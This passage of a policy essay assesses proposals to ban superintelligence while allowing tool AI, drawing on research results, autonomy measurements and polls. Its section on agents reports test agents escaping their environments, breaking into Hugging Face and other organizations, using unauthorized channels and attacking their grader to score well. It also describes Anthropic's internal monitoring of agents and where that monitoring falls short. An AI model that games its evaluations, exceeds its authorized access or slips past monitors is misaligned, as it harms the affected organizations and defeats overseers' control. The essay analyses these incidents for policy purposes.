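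A system built only for mathematics might also have done some of the work, though later. In 2024 two specialized DeepMind systems solved four of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), a general OpenAI model solved five. Its developers said it had received very little training specific to the contest. The general approach did only slightly better, and the comparison is imperfect because the DeepMind systems contained a language model. Mathematics also suits specialized training unusually well. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* that mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems, while cancer research offers neither. For the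 same reason, success in mathematics is weak evidence that a general model would soon cure cancer.

The Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, is a better case against Aguirre. In September 2026, OpenAI's model produced a claimed solution after 88 hours, using a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars in computing. A rule against general agents would have prevented this. But human mathematicians were already close, and Fields medalist Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone expected this to be the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

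The value of the swarm's speed is also unclear. Mathematicians told NPR they believed the 166-page proof was correct but could learn little from it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the written proof, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. A checked proof may be enough for engineers who only need to know whether a statement is true, but anyone who hoped the problem would lead to better models of turbulence still has to wait for people to understand the proof.

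### The enzyme system

On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system lies in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria and consists of a gene for a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene, and a row of repeated sequences that resembles CRISPR.

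About 950 Claude agents searched 1.9 billion groups of proteins for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look. This would take an expert weeks or even months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. People did all the laboratory work.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), Anthropic's unreviewed paper on the result, explains why conventional software had missed the system. A typical search program sorts what it finds by features that people specified beforehand, so it ignores oddities they didn't anticipate. Experts notice oddities but cannot read billions of sequences. One of the viruses had been in the public record since 2021, when its discoverers described the enzyme but not the repeats.

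This is a good argument for a general model, but a weaker one for an autonomous agent. Anthropic also gave seven of its models the DNA and asked them to describe the system. When researchers pasted the sequence into the question, the four most capable models noticed the repeats at least 90% of the time. When one model instead received the same data in files, along with analysis tools, its rate fell to 32%, partly because it often didn't read a long enough stretch of DNA. These figures come from Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). The article also reports that, in the same week, a team including Stanford researchers published similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes, using a model trained only on DNA. A narrow system therefore made a comparable discovery at about the same time.

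A scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputes that Claude worked independently. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched that work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Yoon and colleagues say the session records show Claude recognizing the repeats by reading the DNA directly. Both accounts could be true, because earlier conversations could have influenced the model's training, and a record of one session can't rule that out. If the Copenhagen team had already found the system, a ban on agents would have delayed only the system's publication.

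Nobody has benefited from the discovery so far. Anthropic's experiments confirmed that bacteria make small RNA molecules from the repeats, but not that the enzyme works or that the system can edit genes, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026).

The table gives a rough estimate of how much later each result would have come if people had been allowed only tools.

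| Result | System that produced it | Likely delay with tools only |
|---|---|---|
| AI weather forecasts | Narrow | None |
| Driverless taxis | Narrow and autonomous | None |
| Rentosertib | Narrow systems and human chemists | None |
| 372 claimed results in mathematics | General model, usually with one prompt | None if passive oracles are tools; otherwise unknown, and perhaps decades for some |
| Navier-Stokes proof | Swarm of general agents | Possibly short, since mathematicians were close |
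| Enzyme system with repeats | About 950 general agents | Weeks or months of expert work, once somebody decided to look |

All of these estimates assume that narrow systems would have developed equally well on their own, but no one has observed an economy limited to tool AI. Narrow and general AI now share methods, chips and investors. The Evo models, for example, work on principles similar to those of large language models. Aguirre expects that limits on large models would lead companies to spend their money on smaller, more specialized ones. That could happen, but investors who are paying for a chance at superintelligence might take their money elsewhere.

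Aguirre suggests that existing models have a lot of unused ability. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that models of GPT-4's size, with further refinement, could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". This is one economist's guess, but if it is even partly right, people could keep getting new benefits from models of this size long after a halt in training larger ones.

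### The cost of waiting

Aguirre admits that "it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases", and calls this a real drawback. He would still wait, because people could build superintelligence later if necessary but could not undo a catastrophe. He argues that almost everyone would still receive the benefits after a delay, and that new treatments would be of little use if unstable AI led to a global war.

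One objection to waiting is that about 60 million people die each year. More than a billion would die during a 20-year wait, so "almost everyone" would no longer be accurate. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, is the best-known account of what those people might miss. It considers the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives and suggests that biology could make 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in that time.

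A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose superintelligence would prevent *D* deaths a year that tools could not, and a ban delays it by *T* years. If waiting lowers the chance of human extinction by *q*, and *N* people are alive, waiting saves more lives on average when

*q* × *N* > *D* × *T*

With *D* at 30 million, *T* at 10 years and *N* at 8.2 billion, *q* has to exceed about 3.7 percentage points. Tegmark would readily accept that it does, since he puts the chance of losing control without regulation at over 90%. Ball puts the chance of a deadly takeover at 0.01%, which is too low for a 10-year delay to be worth it. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting. So would counting years of life lost instead of deaths, because most people who die of disease are old, while extinction would also kill children.

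*D* is probably the most exaggerated number in the debate. It should include only deaths that superintelligence could prevent and tools could not. If Javorsky is right that poor data and bad incentives are what hold cancer research back, many deaths would occur under either policy. But a low *D* also means that superintelligence has less to offer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it would be powerful enough to end humanity. An advocate of the ban has to explain why such a machine would be much better at overcoming people than disease. One possible answer is that an attacker needs only one plan to work, while a drug has to work in millions of different bodies and pass years of trials.

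A commenter on *the costs of caution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, revises a popular comparison that asks who would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. The commenter says almost nobody would board if it were flying to an ordinary country, but answers would be more mixed if it were flying to a utopia without disease or scarcity. A terminally ill patient might reasonably board. With superintelligence, however, everyone else has to board too, including healthy people who would have preferred a later flight.

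### Dangerous knowledge

Aguirre's second claim is that people can probably manage tools "if there is will and coordination". He divides the risks of tools into four classes and treats them separately from the danger of agents that act without authorization. In the first class, a tool gives many people knowledge or skill that used to require an organization. Someone who wants chemical weapons today has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to break the law, but an obedient AI system could replace the team.

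*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial by the research group Active Site, is the best experiment on this risk. It assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The result is therefore consistent with anything from a small hindrance to a large advantage.

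This is good news about novices using the models of mid-2025, but it is much less informative about the models of late 2026, or about a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step. The trial tested general chatbots, and narrow systems can be dangerous in this way too. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used the Evo models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. They made nearly 300 of the genomes in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses (Ozkan, 2026, *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time*). The designed viruses killed *E. coli* better than natural ones, so they might help treat infections that resist antibiotics. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but anyone can download the model, and a user with the right skills could add them.

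Aguirre thinks improvements in current safety training may be enough to stop such misuse as long as companies control access, and he wants strict limits on what developers release for download. He writes in a footnote that any level of AI capability will probably spread in the long run, because it is useful software. If so, the limits would mainly give people time to build other defences, such as screening DNA orders, which Ball favours.

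### Impersonation

The second class is machines that pass for people, whether in scam calls or in public debate. Language models can already do this in short conversations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was human. The judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like a particular kind of young internet user, and 36% of the time without those instructions. Much of the risk therefore depends on the user's instructions, so a test of the model as sold could miss it.

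The harm to individuals is often cruder. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Grok's image generator followed users' requests, which required no superhuman ability or autonomy, and xAI could have limited it beforehand.

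Aguirre's remedies are laws against impersonation, liability for developers, and technical marks that show where an image or text came from. These seem practical for large companies that could lose a product. They work less well against a fraudster with a downloaded model, who can leave out the mark.

### Displaced labour

Aguirre is least optimistic about work. He thinks that a ban on AGI would save many jobs from complete replacement by agents, but that huge displacement is still probable over a period of years. He cites economic modelling by Anton Korinek and colleagues in which wages rise as AI automates parts of a job, then collapse once AI automates nearly all of it. In that model, a ban could keep the economy in the stage where wages rise. Even so, he thinks governments would probably need to provide a universal income or assets.

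Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists associated with Stanford, have tracked AI's effect on young workers. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find a general loss of jobs. The pattern is consistent with AI doing the tasks that employers used to give to beginners, while experienced workers use it to do more.

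AI may not have caused the whole gap, since interest rates and earlier over-hiring also affected fields such as software. The effect of a ban is also uncertain. Some employers may have stopped training beginners because they expect much stronger AI soon, and a credible ban would remove that reason. Others already get enough from current systems to do without beginners. The Statement would leave all of those systems legal, and classifying them as tools would not help people who have lost entry-level jobs to them.

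### Manipulation

The last class Aguirre describes is persuasion and the capture of attention. He expects companies to move from choosing what people see to generating content that each person finds hard to stop watching, and he says society's failure to control social media "does not bode well".

The evidence since then supports his concern. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The participants had agreed to take part, and someone who can close the window may be harder to persuade. But donations are a better measure of persuasion than questionnaire answers, because donors gave up money to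 act on what they had heard.

Distinguishing tools from autonomous systems helps less with persuasion than with other classes of risk. A chatbot persuades by producing text, so even a perfectly passive one can do it. Aguirre relies mainly on human involvement to protect against autonomous systems, but with persuasion the risk is that the system changes the judgement of the person involved. Persuasive ability also doesn't depend only on a model's size. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), found that extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive and tended to make their claims less accurate. A cap on training computation would do little to prevent these effects.

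Aguirre suggests giving AI assistants a legal duty of loyalty to their users, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. The duty would forbid an assistant from quietly steering its user towards an advertiser's product. It would not protect other people the assistant talks to. If a charity or political party used an assistant to persuade people, the assistant would owe its loyalty to the charity or party.

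## How AI products gained autonomy in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, when *Keep the Future Human* appeared, most general-purpose AI systems answered a question and then waited for the next one. Aguirre wrote that autonomy, including long-range planning, "lags in AI systems", although the big companies were working hard on it and had called 2025 the "year of the agent". By the summer of 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code, and agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had broken into other organizations' computers.

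### Longer tasks

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks this change with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human's time. One can write such a curve as

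*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated a horizon of roughly 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released shortly before Aguirre's essay. METR (2026) revised the estimate to 60 minutes after enlarging the set of tasks. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and measured a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is four doublings of the revised figure in about 13 months. However, METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the result mainly shows that the model had reached the limit of the test.

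The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run alone. METR says agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed, but they often fail. If *k* were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have an 80% chance at a four-hour task, and would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee might need much less than 16 hours for the same work. Agents also do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar growth but very different horizons.

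Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an AI that worked on a coding task for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. The task was one of the largest in a test called MirrorCode. The best model solved only 56% of the test, but working for 19 days without intervention clearly fits the phrase "without significant human oversight" in FLI's test for strong autonomy.

Some of the progress came from methods that a limit on training computation would barely affect. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that the year's gains in mathematics and science came mostly without larger training runs. Developers had trained models to reason by rewarding them for answers that a computer could verify. If agents improved in the same way, Aguirre's caps would have allowed much of their growth in autonomy.

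### How much people still supervise

Anthropic has tried to measure how its customers divide work with Claude. In February 2025 it classed 57% of use as augmentation, in which a person and Claude work together, and 43% as automation, in which Claude does the task directly, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that a later edition of the study found businesses automated nearly eight in ten interactions. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that just over half of conversations in its own chat product were still collaborative, while automation dominated among customers who connect their software to Claude directly.

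So the chat product had not turned into an agent, at least for most of its users. The same models did far more work without people when companies built them into other software, which fits the harness experiments. But automation in this sense doesn't require an agent. A shop that sends Claude ten thousand customer reviews to sort is presumably automating, although each answer takes only one step. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Axios that the distinction between delegating a task and working on it together was "subtle".

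The best figures on supervision come from inside Anthropic. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Another program checked every action before the agent could carry it out. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked over 21,000, or one in 47,000. A slower system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them, or roughly one in 2,000, to people.

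This is a serious monitoring system, but it falls some way short of Aguirre's requirement that people be deeply and centrally involved, and it does not meet his alternative requirement of a numerical guarantee. One in 47,000 is the rate at which the monitor flagged actions, and nobody outside the company can tell how many harmful actions it missed or how many harmless ones it stopped.

People have become the slow step, much as Gwern predicted in his economic argument. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it, and that the company described this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Anthropic can hire reviewers, accept less code, or let AI do more of the reviewing, which is the cheapest option and removes people from the decision to accept the code.

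### AI that helps to build AI

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

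Anthropic made these measurements itself from internal records such as Slack messages, and it acknowledges that its own models did the ratings. A model might rate its own contribution generously, and staff might write more about the work they gave to Claude. If the method stayed the same, neither problem could easily turn less than 1% into 26% in six months, so the direction is more credible than the exact number. The figure covers only supervised work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models, but the figure measures Claude's share of the work, not the speed of development. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and save little time if the remaining tasks determine how long development takes.

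OpenAI made a comparable claim the same month. It said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Its researchers already use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once.

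Estimates of the overall effect on speed rose during the autumn. In its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more but did not claim a doubling. In November METR published the results of a long investigation inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its main conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

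METR is more independent than Anthropic, and its investigators had not expected a large effect. But the range is wide enough to include a modest speed-up, and a year of faster progress does not show that the pace will last. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed some of the evidence that influenced METR most. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had noted a similar problem with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied substantially on unpublished evidence.

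### Why a coding tool matters to the ban

A program that writes code is not a superintelligence, and the Statement does not forbid it. But people build AI by writing code and running experiments, so a better coding agent shortens the time it takes to build later systems, including superintelligence. A laboratory that expected to need two years to reach superintelligence might need only one, and officials would have less time to notice that a legal project was approaching the limit.

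Faster research would also weaken fixed limits on computation. Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year. If AI doubled the pace of research into those methods, the yearly reduction would be ninefold. Aguirre's agency would then have to lower its cap from 10^27 to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP after one year to keep the most capable permitted AI systems from improving. However, METR measured the general progress of models, and their efficiency may not have improved at the same rate.

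A bank's programmers can write payroll software with the same agent that Anthropic's staff use to design the next Claude, so classifying the product does not separate the two uses. A regulator would do better to look at where people use the agent. Rules based on use are generally weak for general-purpose AI, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and officials could inspect those companies.

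Aguirre's demand for a halt to recursive self-improvement does not settle what drafters should forbid. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI research takes place at AL3 or above, so a ban starting at AL3 would stop nearly all of it in its present form. A ban starting at AL4 would affect about a quarter. A ban on AL5 alone would change nothing today, although it might prevent the most dangerous step. Drafters who wanted to protect coding tools would probably choose a higher level, which would give companies a reason to keep a supervisor nominally in charge.

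### Agents that acted outside their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find weaknesses in software when some agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research prototype, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. OpenAI's investigation, published on 26 August, found that they had communicated through unauthorized channels and run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

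The agents reached some private data and credentials, but OpenAI said that customers' data and Hugging Face's services were unaffected. The late detection is more worrying than the damage because it casts doubt on whether such systems are controllable. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers activity from 9 to 13 July, and the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on 19 July.

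Hugging Face's team believed that the agents were after the test's reference solutions. According to IBTimes UK, Amodei said that they also tried to break into the system that graded them. Both accounts suggest that the agents were trying to score well, which would explain the break-in without a hidden wish for power. Regulators still have reason for concern, because a system can do serious harm while trying to get a good score.

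Anthropic then checked its own records. At the end of July, it revealed that its models had breached three organizations, Mousicos (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*. Anadolu Agency added that the breaches occurred in badly configured tests going back to April. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) described further unauthorized actions in August by agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, again during security evaluations.

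The total number of incidents is hard to interpret. Mills (2026), in Axios' *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and had disclosed only 27 of those cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says every large developer faces the same risks, according to Inc. Russia.

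The companies were deliberately testing these agents' ability to hack, and OpenAI had reduced the prototype's safeguards, so a customer's coding assistant is much less likely to attack anyone. But the incidents count against the assumption that people control any system below superintelligence. None of these models came close to the Statement's threshold, so the Statement would have allowed all of them. Under Aguirre's tiers they would presumably have been in RT-3, where a developer needs an approved safety plan before training begins.

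### The pauses

In early September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, Ghaffary reports. Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The problem came back on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, when an agent got out of its environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

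Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. By November, the release of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also uncertain, though OpenAI had not linked any delay to the incidents.

### Market pressure or design choice

These two years arguably confirm that the market turns tools into agents. Businesses automated more than individuals did, and Anthropic's engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. People inside the industry also say they cannot easily slow down. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government for help (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, which Clark reprinted, describes every company and country as "under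 intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. If that is right, an exemption for tools would need active policing, because companies would keep pushing exempt products towards autonomy.

Autonomy can also be seen as the result of decisions that people could have made differently. Companies chose to spend heavily on agents, and someone at OpenAI chose to test a model with reduced safeguards in an environment that could not contain it. Anthropic's chat product stayed mostly collaborative while its models worked alone elsewhere, so product design evidently affects autonomy. The pauses also show that a company can stop when it wants to, even while competing with other companies.

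They are weaker evidence of what companies will do without a law. OpenAI acted after its agents had already harmed somebody, and its pause in training did not prevent the escape on 20 September. The competitive pressure the employees describe comes from the fear that rivals will carry on, so a rule binding every company would reduce it. Driverless cars are a modest precedent for such a rule. Companies had strong commercial reasons to remove the human driver, but California made them obtain permits first, and the industry still grew. A rule on agents would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a car has a driver but not how many steps an agent takes inside a data centre.

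On balance, the record suggests that rules could have changed the trend, but gives little reason to think that an exemption alone would have. The Statement has no rule on autonomy, so the companies would have faced the same incentives and could have sold the same agents under it. A law that did limit autonomy would need frequent enforcement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that time horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, they grow eightfold in a year, so a product that a regulator approved as a tool could be running on a far more capable model by its next annual review.

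Governments have only begun to build the capacity for that. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the United States and China to develop common guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. OpenAI has started a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs that models are hiding unwanted behaviour. However, it may examine only the models and training periods agreed beforehand, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property.

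## What polls show about support for tools without superintelligence

When FLI launched the Statement, Aguirre said that many people want powerful AI tools and that the public finds the race to smarter-than-human AI unacceptable. Public opinion matters to the ban because the Statement calls for keeping it in place until there is scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in". American polls show that most people want AI to develop more slowly or under stricter rules, and that far more people oppose building superintelligence now than support it. The polls show much less about support for tools, because pollsters seldom offer them as an alternative.

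### FLI's poll

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) appeared three days before the Statement. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, recruiting them by text message and through a survey panel. The reported margin of error, 2.2 percentage points, is the figure for a simple random sample, 1.96 × √(0.25/2,000), so it does not account for weighting, question wording, or differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't.

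Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) first described superhuman AI to respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". This description is close to the definition in the Statement's context paragraph. Respondents also read that proponents expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks.

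The table shows how they thought superhuman AI should be developed. The figures marked "about" follow by subtraction from the published ones.

| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only once it is proven safe and controllable | About 34% |
| Classed by the pollster as ambiguous | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | About 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |
| Not in any of these groups | About 4% |

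FLI's headline figure of 64% is the sum of the first two rows. Hardin's press release describes all 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement, but nearly half of them said superhuman AI should never be built. Only the second row matches the Statement, which would allow superintelligence eventually.

The 73% who favoured robust regulation were answering a different set of questions, in which people rated several approaches separately. They supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, which 12% opposed. Regulation like that of pharmaceuticals got similar results, and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. Regulation like that of software also ranked above the pause, so at least 64% must have supported it, and at least 28% must have supported both (64 + 64 − 100). Those two policies are hard to combine, because companies usually release software first and fix it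 later, while the pause would last until safety was proven. The respondents evidently liked the general idea of regulating AI, but these answers do not show which policy they would choose if they could have only one.

### Where the 95% comes from

In the press release, Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". FLI does not show how it got the number, but it almost certainly subtracted the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible from 100%. The 95% therefore includes the ambiguous group, the few people in no group, and those who would let companies build superhuman AI through normal business processes. Together they make up 31% of the sample, almost a third of Tegmark's 95%.

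The statement is defensible if taken literally, since a person who wants normal commercial development has not asked for a race. But it is poor evidence for a ban, because 31% of the sample asked for neither a ban nor proof of safety. The press release also exaggerates by equating the 5% with support for the "status quo of unregulated development". The answer about normal business processes describes the status quo at least as well. Counting both answers would raise the figure to 16%, which is still a small minority and a good result for FLI.

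Tegmark used the number again in his November debate with Ball, saying that 95% of Americans in a new poll "don't actually want to race to superintelligence", according to Shapira's transcript. In Lisbon the same month, he said that 95% of Americans favour AI tools that solve problems over superintelligence, according to Web Summit's AI-generated summary. He also called such tools "95% AI". If the summary is accurate, he was citing the poll for a preference it had not measured.

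### What the poll asked about tools

None of the questions described in Bryson Gillette's report asked respondents to choose between tools and superintelligence. One question was about how often people use "AI tools like ChatGPT, Claude, image generators, or AI assistants". Most of these are general-purpose products, so Americans who tell a pollster that they like AI tools may mean products that some advocates would not count as tools.

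The closest evidence comes from responses to a list of possible benefits. Curing diseases was the most popular reason to develop expert-level AI, and 83% called it a good reason. But the pollster had described expert-level AI as autonomous systems that independently pursue complex goals and match skilled experts across a wide range of tasks. Aguirre classifies such systems as AGI, not tools, so the result is good evidence that people want cures, but it doesn't show that they want tool AI to provide them.

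In the same poll, 57% said that expert-level AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. At least 40% of respondents must have given both this answer and the one that 83% gave (83 + 57 − 100). They may have wanted the benefits from a safer kind of AI, as FLI hopes, or they may have wanted companies to make expert-level AI safe and then build it. A question about tools could have separated these two groups.

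### Slowing, pausing and banning

Other polls on superintelligence found similar majorities. In an earlier poll, 63% favoured regulation to prevent superintelligence, 16% were against it and 21% were unsure (PC Gamer, *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*). In September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 58% opposed companies building it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The drop from 64% to 58% is not evidence of a trend, because the later poll used a different question and sampled registered voters instead of all adults.

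Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters considered almost the same temporary ban twice. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

This ban was stricter than the Statement's. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), it would have outlawed "building AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence", which would include better general-purpose tools. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Since 66% preferred standards to the ban, at least 48% of voters must have held both views (82 + 66 − 100). Voters who wanted tools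 without superintelligence would answer this way, but so would voters who wanted well-regulated superintelligence. The 82% is probably a little high, because respondents saw no argument against the statement and people tend to agree with statements in surveys.

Several pollsters asked about the pace of AI in September 2026, when the summer's break-ins by AI agents were still in the news. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey by the London firm Public First for Politico. Common Dreams covers one by Data for Progress on Sanders and Casar's bill, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a third. The table also includes a December 2025 Fox News poll from Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025).

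| Source | What respondents could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balara | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
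| Blaze Media | Pause AI development, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Common Dreams | Support or oppose pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options on pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Support for some kind of halt ranges from 21% to 68%. The highest figure comes from a question that combined two policies, so people who wanted the pause but not the permanent ban had to accept or reject both. In FLI's poll, where "never" was one answer among several, only 30% chose it. When people can choose to slow AI down instead of stopping it, many do, and CBS News summarizes its results the same way in the title of *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Fox News warns under its polls that the wording and order of questions can influence results, and the influence is evidently large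 for questions about AI bans.

The polls agree much better on direction. In an AP-NORC poll covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. This unease predates the 2026 incidents. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, although AI has become far more capable.

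### Medicine and other uses

People are more favourable when the question is about a use they value. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found in April 2025 that most Americans saw promise in AI for medical innovation, even though 44% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 38% expected more good. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found them divided in March 2026 about its effect on health care. This may reflect the different wording rather than a change of opinion, since medical innovation suggests new drugs, while health care also includes a chatbot that answers patients instead of a doctor.

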